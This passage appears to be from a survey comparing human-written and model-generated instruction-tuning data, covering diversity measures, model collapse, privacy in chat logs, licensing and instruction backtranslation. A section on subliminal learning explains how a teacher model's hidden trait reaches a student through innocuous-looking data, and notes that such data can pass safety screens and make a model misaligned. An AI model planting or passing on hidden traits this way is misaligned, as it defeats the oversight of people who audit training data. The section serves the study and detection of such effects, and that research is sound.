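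Researchers usually measure difficulty by having a language model rate each prompt. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0 (very easy) to 4 (very hard). Such ratings depend on what looks hard to the rater. A long list of constraints looks hard, while the Warsaw student's "Timetable?" looks easy, although no assistant could answer it without asking a clarifying question. A high average rating also doesn't show that a set is varied, since a model trained only on hard prompts learns nothing about easy ones.

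Languages can simply be counted, but a count gives a language with ten prompts the same weight as one with a million. The effective number of languages corrects for this:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of prompts in language $k$. Ten equally common languages score 10. If one language has 91 per cent of the prompts and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the score is about 1.6. The score does not depend on whether a speaker or a translation program wrote the prompts.

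Diversity of viewpoint is harder to measure. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge each pair of replies to open-ended requests and calculated the entropy of their votes, which is the sum inside the formula above, including the minus sign. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion divides evenly. High entropy can reflect different tastes, but also careless voting. Jiang and colleagues found that LLM judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. A project that relies on one judge records a single verdict instead of a range of opinions, and OpenAssistant also lost some of that range when it merged its volunteers' rankings into one.

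### Human and generated prompts side by side

Zhang and colleagues compared 22,079 of OpenAssistant's English user messages with 81,673 prompts from Self-Instruct. They weighted each word more heavily if it was common in one dataset and rare in the others. The top word was "output" in Self-Instruct (0.766) and "write" in OpenAssistant (0.307). "Output" is part of the format of Self-Instruct's examples, so we can infer little about the tasks from it. But Self-Instruct's most frequent phrases also include "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", evidently because GPT-3 repeatedly generated it as sample text. OpenAssistant's volunteers also repeated phrases, such as "you to act as", which probably comes from a popular role-play template.

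The evidence on diversity of meaning is less clear. In a plot of 500 prompts from each dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Instruct had a "broad and even" spread. However, the plot shows only two of the embeddings' 384 dimensions. Across all 384, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT were the most dispersed of the seven datasets, each with an average distance of 0.79 from the centre, followed by Dolly with 0.75. They give no figure for Self-Instruct, but their ranking implies that it was below 0.75. The two least dispersed datasets each covered a single field, business or medicine. By this measure OpenAssistant is more diverse than Self-Instruct, even though the comparison leaves out more than half of OpenAssistant's user messages because they weren't in English.

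Later generated sets also repeat themselves more than human ones. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two human-written datasets with two in which a model wrote prompts as different invented people. One of their measures is the compression ratio, the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio indicates repetition. Lower values mean more variety in every column:

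| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Compression ratio | Repetition of long phrases | Similarity of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees | 2.58 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| PersonaHub | Model with personas | 2.84 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | Model with personas | 3.20 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

The human datasets were also more diverse on the two remaining measures. The generated datasets contain only prompts for practising instruction-following, which may share more phrasing than the prompts in Dolly's eight categories.

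When a model works from varied source texts, its prompts can be more varied than people's. In *SELF-FOVEATE*, Li, Lu and Zhao (2025) had models write questions about Wikipedia passages, steering them towards minor details, links between distant facts and figures of speech. Compared with the crowd-written questions in the SQuAD dataset, the generated ones were slightly less varied in wording (0.665 against 0.695) and slightly more varied in meaning (0.851 against 0.840). The same was true of HotpotQA, though the difference in meaning was larger (0.835 against 0.786). The generated and crowd-written questions were about different passages, so small differences mean little.

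Logs of real users aren't clearly more diverse in meaning either. On the formula for $D$, WildChat scored 0.93, Magpie 0.92 and Evol-Instruct 0.88. Du and colleagues placed 20,000 instructions from each of four datasets on a two-dimensional map of meaning, divided the map into 40,000 cells and calculated the entropy of each dataset's spread across them. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of real users, scored 4.65, between Alpaca's 4.37 and Magpie's 4.98. Repeated messages probably lowered LMSYS-Chat-1M's score. The ranking is more informative than the scores, which are oddly low. Even with natural logarithms, Magpie's corresponds to an even spread over only about 145 cells.

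Replies follow a similar pattern to prompts. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human replies scored 89 for variety of wording and model-written replies scored 80, while their scores for variety of meaning were close, at 0.97 and 0.95.

### Why generated sets narrow

Language models tend to give common answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from WildChat users, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between replies from different models was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Using several models to generate training data may therefore add less variety than the number of models suggests.

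Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated requests as their baseline, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two replies to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

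When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, the replies converged on one idea, with 80.5 per cent comparing time to a river. People might well do the same, since the comparison is ancient, but neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

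The seed tasks also limit the diversity of a generated set. Self-Instruct repeatedly prompted GPT-3 with examples from the same 175 tasks. Alpaca was generated from those seeds too, and its instructions had the narrowest spread on Du and colleagues' map.

A method that stops using its seed instructions risks losing variety, because each round can draw only on the previous round's output. Suppose one instruction in a thousand concerns beekeeping and the next round starts from 1,000 instructions drawn at random. The chance that none of them concerns beekeeping is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no example remains to prompt the model to write about it again. A subject that makes up a tenth of the pool is practically certain to survive, so rare subjects disappear first. Researchers call this kind of loss over repeated training "model collapse". Keeping the original human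 data in the training set limits it.

### Five rounds of training on generated data

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested what happens when the human data stays. They started with five small tuned models and human-written problems for four tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new problems, GPT-5 mini checked and corrected the answers, and 500 of the new examples joined the training set. Luo and colleagues then trained the original model again on everything collected so far. For comparison, they trained it on the human problems alone. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, including the result for their own method, KITE:

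| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

All five models did worse with Self-Instruct's problems added than without them. The differences are less than a point, and some of those on individual tests are within the variation between runs.

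Luo and colleagues looked for the cause in separate skills. They had a language model list the skills that each problem requires, then estimated which ones the trained model had mastered. Their method assumes that a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time if it has every required skill and 10 per cent of the time if it lacks one. On school-level word problems, training Llama 3 8B on generated data strengthened skills that were already good, such as handling money, and weakened poor ones, such as algebra and scheduling. The model generated more problems that used its stronger skills, then trained on them. These estimates are rough because the skill labels and the two percentages are assumptions.

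A simplified case shows why lost variety can be so costly. For a linear model with $d$ features and $T$ training examples, the expected error on real data is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{T-d-1}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_\star \Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers, and $\Sigma_\star$ and $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ describe how much the features vary in the real data and in the training data. With two unrelated features that vary equally in both, the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is $1 + 1 = 2$. If the second feature's variance in training falls to a tenth, the trace becomes $1 + 10 = 11$ and the error is five and a half times as large. A language model isn't linear, so the formula illustrates the mechanism without predicting its size.

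KITE makes three changes. First, it prompts the model to write problems that require skills the model is weak in. Second, as the model writes them, KITE multiplies each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75, so the tenth most likely token gains a factor of about 5.6 relative to the first. Third, it has the model answer each of 2,000 candidate problems ten times and keeps 500 of those on which the answers disagree moderately. Full agreement suggests that the model has little to learn from a problem, while extreme disagreement suggests that the problem is too hard for it.

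On Llama 3 8B, removing the search for weak skills lowered the average score from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the change to token probabilities, which made the text more random, lowered it only to 44.9, so most of the benefit came from the search. In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, scores kept rising for nine rounds, but by less each time.

These results concern problems with right answers, not conversation. GPT-5 mini corrected the answers, so the experiment is partly distillation, although the model also corrected the Self-Instruct answers. Luo and colleagues didn't test 2,500 additional human problems, which might have worked even better.

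### When a model's own text helps it

Narrow data isn't always harmful in the short term. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generate about five million tokens given only the marker that begins a document. They then trained the model on this text without prompts, filters or corrections. The model improved somewhat in reasoning, mathematics and code, though one of the gains in mathematics soon faded. Training on the same amount of text from a public multilingual collection brought no such gains.

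Text from other models helped the student less than its own text did. The next best source was Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of the student. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, was less useful, and text from a Llama model often made the student worse. Qwen's text wasn't simply better, because it didn't help a Llama student more than Llama's own text did. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the value of generated text depends on the match between source and student.

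Alemohammad and colleagues could not explain the match by how predictable the text was to the student, although predictability had seemed important in the experiments on human and model-written solutions. One set of text from Qwen and one from Llama had almost the same average loss under the Qwen student (9.10 and 9.01 per token) but opposite effects on its reasoning. The researchers suspect that related models share an internal structure that makes each other's text easier to use, but they did not measure this.

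They attribute the gains to abilities the model already has, which training brings out. A Llama model trained on its own text improved on some multiple-choice tests but not in mathematics, and it got worse at programming. Luo and colleagues' models likewise improved at what they already did well. A single round of self-training on plain text can therefore raise scores without adding variety, and it offers little to a project that needs an assistant to learn something new.

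### Personas, topic trees and planned coverage

Developers often try to make a generated set more diverse by giving the model a persona, such as a nurse or a retired judge, and asking what that person would want. But the personas in large collections like PersonaHub are machine-written, so they may lack diversity too.

Kambhatla and colleagues also tested how much personas change replies. Two models answered 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly without a persona, with a short one ("a PR manager") and with a detailed one that added the manager's experience and clients. DeepSeek-V3's compression ratio, which is lower when wording is more varied, fell from 2.36 to 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either. Simply asking Llama to be as brief as the human writers lowered its ratio more, to 2.57. With detailed personas and the same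 length limit, DeepSeek reached 2.20, compared with 2.51 for the Databricks employees' own replies. A model can therefore use more varied wording than people, although DeepSeek's replies were still slightly more alike in content.

Changing the request has the same limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues told their models to write as a poet known for startling, cliché-free imagery. The replies looked far more varied, with a measure of how many independent directions their embeddings spread across rising from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

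Instructions about style also work better on some models than others. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), a study of generated shopping queries, specifying the sentence structure produced the most varied wording. Queries from Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 became much more varied, while those from Qwen3 became more repetitive.

Topic trees directly control which subjects the prompts cover. A person or a model lists broad topics and divides each into narrower ones, and the generator writes prompts for every branch. GenQA used a simple tree of topics and subtopics. The method guarantees that every listed topic appears, but it cannot add topics missing from the list.

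Du and colleagues built the tree for their dataset, Infinity Instruct, from existing data. They gathered about seven million instructions from public datasets and had a model tag each with the knowledge and skills it required. After merging near-duplicate tags, they grouped the remaining 21,378 detailed tags into broad domains. They then chose 1.2 million of the instructions as seeds because they had rare tags, required more than four skills, or were hard for a base model to learn. They used Evol-Instruct to turn these seeds into new instructions, and had a stronger model write extra ones wherever a trained model performed badly. The final dataset had about 1.47 million examples.

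Infinity Instruct had the widest spread on the map, 5.02 compared with Magpie's 4.98, and the highest average difficulty of the four datasets. Llama 3 8B trained on it won 36.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.7 per cent with Magpie and 14.6 per cent with WildChat. But Infinity Instruct is also several times as large as Magpie, and WildChat's replies came from older models, so coverage alone doesn't explain the differences. In a more informative experiment, Du and colleagues trained the same model on subsets of 20,000 examples that differed in coverage and difficulty. Scores rose with both, and seemed more sensitive to coverage.

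Du and colleagues discarded every tag that appeared fewer than 100 times, treating it as noise. Even the rarest subjects they kept are therefore ones that people or models had written about at least 100 times, and the tagging misses subjects that are nearly absent from public datasets.

### Languages with few speakers online

Both sources cover many languages poorly. Most prompts in the 129 datasets that Zhang and colleagues catalogued are in English and come from Western platforms. Bootstrapping works badly for a language that is scarce in the base model's training data, because the model generates poor text in that language and can cover few of the subjects its speakers care about. Volunteer projects need enough speakers with time and an internet connection to write the prompts and check one another's work. OpenAssistant's mix of languages depended partly on who happened to publicise the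 website.

In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) mainly sought to cover many languages. Cohere, an AI company, and a community of volunteer researchers recruited fluent speakers around the world to write prompts and replies in their own languages. They also built a much larger collection by fitting existing datasets into templates and machine-translating others.

Speakers of a language can ask about local schools, food or law the way people around them would. Translation adds far more text, but it keeps the subjects of the original, and translation programs tend to be weakest in the languages where they are most needed. In the Japanese experiment, models trained on translated prompts learned to answer in Japanese but gained little knowledge of Japan. Counting the languages in a dataset doesn't show whether speakers wrote the text or it was translated.

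Personas are a poor substitute for speakers. A project can prompt a model to write as a farmer in northern Ghana, but Kambhatla and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such prompts produced stereotypes. Recognizing the stereotypes takes someone who knows the place, and a project that used personas because it lacked speakers is unlikely to have such a person.

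## What can outsiders check?

Anyone who downloads OpenAssistant's corpus can read the messages its reviewers rejected, along with the ratings they gave the rest. Logged corpora such as WildChat show what real users typed, but they can also expose private details about those users. A project that generates its data can publish the whole procedure for others to rerun, although it usually can't say what data the generator was trained on. Even when everything is published, outsiders can miss a trait that a model picks up from the text, because the text may show no sign of it.

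Someone auditing a dataset would want to know who wrote it, whether the writers agreed to its use, what rules they followed, what the collectors removed, who may reuse it and whether anyone could repeat the process. The answers depend on the type of dataset:

| Question | Crowd-sourced (OpenAssistant) | Logged (WildChat) | Bootstrapped, with an open-weight generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Volunteers known only by a code, plus some model text | Anonymous users and named OpenAI models | A named model, trained on text by mostly unknown people |
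| Did they agree? | Yes, to a public dataset | The users did, but not the people they wrote about | Often not, in the case of the people whose text trained the generator |
| What rules applied? | Published guidelines | No guidelines on what to ask | Prompts and code, if published |
| What did the collectors remove? | Rejected messages, released in a separate file | Personal details that software could find | Whatever the filters reject, which a rerun can show |
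| Who may reuse it? | Anyone, under a permissive licence | Anyone who gives credit, in the latest version | Depends on the generator's licence |
| Can others repeat it? | The software, but not the volunteers' work | Only with new users and newer models | Yes, approximately |

### OpenAssistant's rules and rejected messages

Each message in OpenAssistant's files comes with an anonymous code for its writer, the date, the reviewers' ratings and a flag if the project knew that a model had written it. An outsider can use the codes to measure how much of the corpus one account wrote, or to train a model without that account's messages.

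The published guidelines help outsiders tell deliberate choices from accidents. For example, a model trained on the corpus may decline to give its own opinions because the guidelines for volunteers defined the assistant as having none by default. Kilcher and colleagues write that their models' replies were highly consistent with the guidelines, but give no measurement. The guidelines also prohibited private information about other people and any text that broke the law in Germany, the UK, the United States or the volunteer's own country. The paper reprints the guidelines as they stood when it was written, but volunteers could propose changes on GitHub, so the earliest contributors may have worked under different rules.

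Most usefully for an auditor, the project released the messages it had left out. Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is, on 74,781 messages in five languages. These are the average scores as percentages:

| | Deleted (3,422 messages) | Retained (71,359 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Obscenity | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Insults | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Sexually explicit content | 1.4 | 0.2 |

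Kilcher and colleagues take the difference as evidence that moderation worked. But the scores are low in both groups, so most of the deleted messages must have been removed for other reasons, such as factual errors, poor grammar, a wrong language label or being below another deleted message in the conversation.

It is also hard to tell from the averages how much toxic text the moderators missed. If each score is the probability that a message is toxic, about 160 of the deleted messages and 700 of the retained ones were toxic, and moderators caught less than a fifth of the total. They probably caught a larger share than that, because tiny scores for harmless text add up over 71,000 messages and inflate the estimate of 700. The files are public, so anyone can check by reading the highest-scoring messages that remain.

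The OpenAssistant corpus is much cleaner than the chat logs, even if its moderators missed some messages. A moderation tool from OpenAI flagged 0.5 per cent of user messages in OpenAssistant, compared with 3.1 per cent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1 per cent in WildChat. The low rate may be due as much to the guidelines as to the moderators, since volunteers were told not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse.

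### Consent and personal information in logs

*WildChat* (2024) reports that users had to accept an agreement about the collection and sharing of their data, and then confirm a second time, before they could open the chatbot. Users of the website behind *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) consented by accepting its terms of use. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that people had made public through the chatbots' own sharing features. Someone who created a link to show a friend an answer may never have thought about its use in research or training.

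Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. They list ten languages that the software covered, but count 68 in the corpus. They also replaced each user's internet address with a code. They warn that researchers could link one person's conversations, because the same address always gives the same code.

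*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study based on WildChat, points out that sensitive material remained in the dataset. *Trust No Bot* (2024) describes the kinds that software for detecting personal information misses: stories that reveal a user's sexual preferences, mentions of drug use, and private e-mails and text messages pasted word for word. The user may have agreed twice to publication, but the other people in those e-mails never saw the agreement.

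Removing what users say about themselves doesn't make them anonymous either. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. For 1,057 users, they removed every message the model flagged as stating a trait such as age, gender or religion, and had the model guess three traits from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

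Country was probably the easiest to guess because language alone would identify many Brazilians. The guesses also relied on stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Most people in a public corpus leave far less text than these participants did, which should lower the risk, but the model reached most of its full-history accuracy on country and gender with only the first 5 per cent of a history.

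Some researchers have responded by publishing less. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers the same four countries, the team decided against a release like WildChat's. They published the topic, purpose and language of each conversation, along with their code, but not the text. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the statistics but can't check whether the labels fit the conversations.

*RealCompanion* (2026) uses text from ten users of a companion app. All ten gave explicit consent, which is one of the grounds on which European law allows the use of sensitive data such as health information. The researchers replaced the names and reworded the text before releasing it. These changes protect the participants but make the released text poor evidence of how people write to a chatbot. The ethics committee that approved the release belonged to the company that manages the data, and no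 independent board took part.

Publishing the text lets outsiders find its faults. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that the later part of WildChat contains huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which look like they came from programs rather than people chatting. The paper also compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, so the corpus is a poor guide to the average person. Anyone can repeat the search for templates, but the comparison depends on Copilot conversations that Microsoft can't release.

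### Rerunning a generated dataset

A generated dataset contains no user conversations that could leak directly, and its makers can publish every seed task, prompt, filter and line of code. If the generator is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, outsiders can also repeat the process, change one step and see what difference it makes. They can't repeat the collection of conversations from volunteers or users in this way.

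Outsiders can read the 52,000 instructions in each of the Self-Instruct and Alpaca datasets, but they can't produce them again. Although the seeds and code are public, in January 2024 OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models that generated the data. If the weights were open, outsiders could still run those models.

In practice, projects often don't fully document how they made their training data. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examines two leading open mixtures, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, each with about a million examples. The models used to generate data are known and include GPT-4o for Tulu 3 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for SmolTalk. But Djuhera and colleagues complain that developers often don't explain which experiments led them to the proportions in which they mixed their sources, so others can't fully replicate the work.

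The examples were public, which was enough for a useful audit. Djuhera and colleagues had a model label at least 97 per cent of them by task, difficulty and quality. It rated about a tenth of the prompts as poor or very poor. They then used the labels to select examples from both sets. The selection was 14 per cent smaller than Tulu 3, and models trained on it did as well or better on key benchmarks.

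The largest gap in what outsiders can check is usually the generator's own training data. Outsiders could trace many of OLMo 2's generated prompts back to its tuning data only because its developers publish that data. With most other generators, nobody outside the company can tell whose words the model is repeating. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the people whose online writing trains language models never consented and don't know about it. Generating new text from such a model doesn't solve that problem, and it makes the original writers harder to trace.

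### Licences and closed models

OpenAssistant has the simplest legal position. Its volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the data, including commercially. Chat logs come with more conditions. The latest version of WildChat mainly requires attribution. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) summarises the licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which permits commercial training but forbids trying to identify people or transferring the data to others. A project could therefore train on those prompts but couldn't include them in its own dataset. ShareChat allows only non-commercial research, and its users must also follow the terms of each chatbot platform the conversations came from.

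Those platform terms also complicate the use of generated data. Companies that sell access to closed models often forbid customers from using the output to build competing models. OpenAI had such a rule in 2023, and Alpaca's makers gave it as one reason for limiting their model to academic research. It is less clear how the rule affects someone who only downloads the data, since the terms are a contract with the customer who generated it. A business has good reason to avoid the question, as Databricks did by having its employees write the Dolly dataset. A permissive licence on the data doesn't remove the doubt. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* lists ShareGPT under Apache 2.0, but whoever chose that licence could not waive OpenAI's terms or the users' rights in their own words.

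New projects can use open-weight teacher models to avoid the restrictions that closed providers place on training with their output, though early open-weight models had restrictions too. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models prohibited using the models' output to improve other language models. In July 2024, the Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban and instead required developers who release a model trained on the output to begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Qwen3 followed a few months later under Apache 2.0, which sets no special conditions on output.

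By 2026, a project could use a strong teacher model without accepting a ban on competing models, as HSS-Synth did with Qwen3. It could also replace the chatbot's replies in an older log with an open-weight model's, so that only the conditions on the prompts still applied. These bans are still a problem for datasets that already contain closed models' text, such as Tulu 3, which includes prompts written by GPT-4o.

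### Traits that don't show in the text

Suppose a project has published everything and an outsider has read every example. The data could still teach a model something that the reader missed. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

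1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

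In one test on a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent with the best of eight training settings, and a reader could not have guessed why from the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, and a simplified case shows why that should matter. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be a matrix describing how the model's outputs for some input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

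$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The product $\delta \cdot \Delta$ would be negative if the student moved away from the teacher's change, and it never is, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student towards its love of wolves. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument fails.

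Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. When they removed Qwen's usual system prompt before asking about animals, the share of answers that were "wolf" fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings.

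Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model while training all of its weights, which contradicts part of that conclusion. They also found it between models that didn't share a starting point. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and measured how much the preference of those students had risen:

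| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student (%) | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but the effect through numbers is much weaker without one. Even the weak results may overstate the practical risk, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the students' general language ability. However, transfer may work better through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text, which is much closer to instruction data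 than numbers are.

Models may not need to be identical copies, either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two differently tuned versions of OLMo 3. The internal direction for a trait in one version helped predict the number lists the other version wrote when it had that trait, though less strongly than the other version's own direction did. The test failed between models from unrelated families.

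In many open projects, the model that generates the data is related to the model trained on it. Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own text, and Magpie used a tuned Llama 3 to write data for the Llama 3 base model. Open-weight teachers make such pairs more convenient, so using them to solve the licence problem increases exposure to this one. A dataset's documentation should at least name the generator's base model and include any system prompt it ran under. The project should also release the generated text, not only the recipe, because Nief and colleagues found that the effect varied much more with the random choices made while generating the data than with those made in training.

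The experiments used teacher models with strong artificial preferences, mostly for animals, so they don't show that ordinary instruction sets are full of hidden traits. But in 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Human contributors can tamper with data too. OpenAssistant's reviewers judged one message at a time, which catches spam and abuse but not a contributor whose replies each look reasonable but all favor the same view. An outsider could look for this pattern by collecting everything one account wrote, unless the contributor used several accounts.

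When reading the training data doesn't reveal a hidden trait, other kinds of inspection may. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers a teacher's hidden trait by searching for the prompt that best explains the training data. The paper's own method identifies the trait from the weights that fine-tuning added to the student, using the base model as a reference and none of the training data. Outsiders can try this only if they have both sets of weights, so a project that wants a thorough audit has to publish its models along with its data.

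## How can the two sources be combined?

The most obvious way to combine human and generated data is to pool two finished datasets. Wang and colleagues did this for their second *Camels* mixture, and Banerjee and colleagues did it on a fixed budget, where it rarely helped. A project can instead have people write one part of each example and a model write the other, as Ma and colleagues did when they had new models answer logged human prompts. Other projects keep human text as the reply and have a model write the prompt, use real prompts as patterns for new ones, or have people judge what models write. Several of these methods work well, but they preserve quite different parts of what people contribute.

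### Human text with model-written prompts

Much of the web consists of text that would make a good reply if someone had asked the right question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model write the missing questions. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language and have a model produce the source sentences. The method has four steps:

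1. Li and colleagues took 3,200 opening prompts from OpenAssistant, all in English, with the replies that volunteers had ranked highest. These were the seed data.
2. They trained LLaMA on the seeds in reverse, so that it learned to predict a prompt from a reply. This backward model then wrote a prompt for each of 502,000 web passages, a step they call self-augmentation.
3. They trained another copy of LLaMA on the seeds in the normal direction and had it rate every new pair from 1 to 5. They call this step self-curation.
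4. They trained a better model on the seeds and the highest-rated pairs, had it rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the second selection.

The strictest version of that selection kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve.

One passage describes Art Deco diamond rings and explains the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts. The backward model wrote the prompt "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era", which the passage answers fairly well. Another passage is a company's advertisement for one-to-one sports coaching. The model invented a business owner who asks what to put in materials for parents, so the advertisement serves as the advice. Humans wrote both passages, but not as replies to these prompts.

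On AlpacaEval, the 65-billion-parameter version won 83.7 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003. A LLaMA model of the same size trained on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples won 71.8 per cent. Length may explain part of the lead, because the selected web passages averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the seed replies. But human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4's preferences.

Training on the seeds and selected web pairs together did much better than training on the seeds alone. Selected web pairs without the seeds did no better than the seeds, and adding unselected web pairs brought no improvement, however many the researchers used. Li and colleagues suggest that the seeds show what an assistant's reply should look like, while the web text widens the range of subjects. Ashok and May's results fit this explanation, since a few human examples also made a large difference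 to their synthetic sets.

The selection was inaccurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs and judged a fifth of them good. Only 44 per cent of the pairs the seed model selected were good, and it found just 9 per cent of the good ones. In the second round, these figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent, still far below GPT-4's 88 and 92. The final model also made elementary mistakes. As an example of better mathematical reasoning, the paper presents an answer in which a man who jogs six miles in 45 minutes is said to run at "13.33 miles per hour". The correct speed is 8, and the seed model had answered 4.

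### Rewriting the page

Web pages contain menus, advertising and awkward phrasing, which a model learns to imitate if developers use them as replies. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, therefore keep the page as source material but have a model write the final reply. Their method, WebR, uses each page in one of two ways:

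- **Web as instruction.** A model writes a request to rework the page. The page and the request together form the prompt, and the model carries out the request.
- **Web as response.** A model guesses which question the page would answer and answers it without looking at the page. It then revises its answer using the page.

One of Jiang and colleagues' pages describes a research group in the British cannabis and hemp industry. In the first mode, the model generated a request for a 200-word version with an overview, headings and a professional tone. In the second, it generated a question about the group's main objectives, and the revised answer added a point about long-term economic evaluation that the first attempt lacked. The researchers used the first mode twice as often as the second. Writing 100,000 pairs with GPT-4o mini cost $38.57, or about 0.04 cents each.

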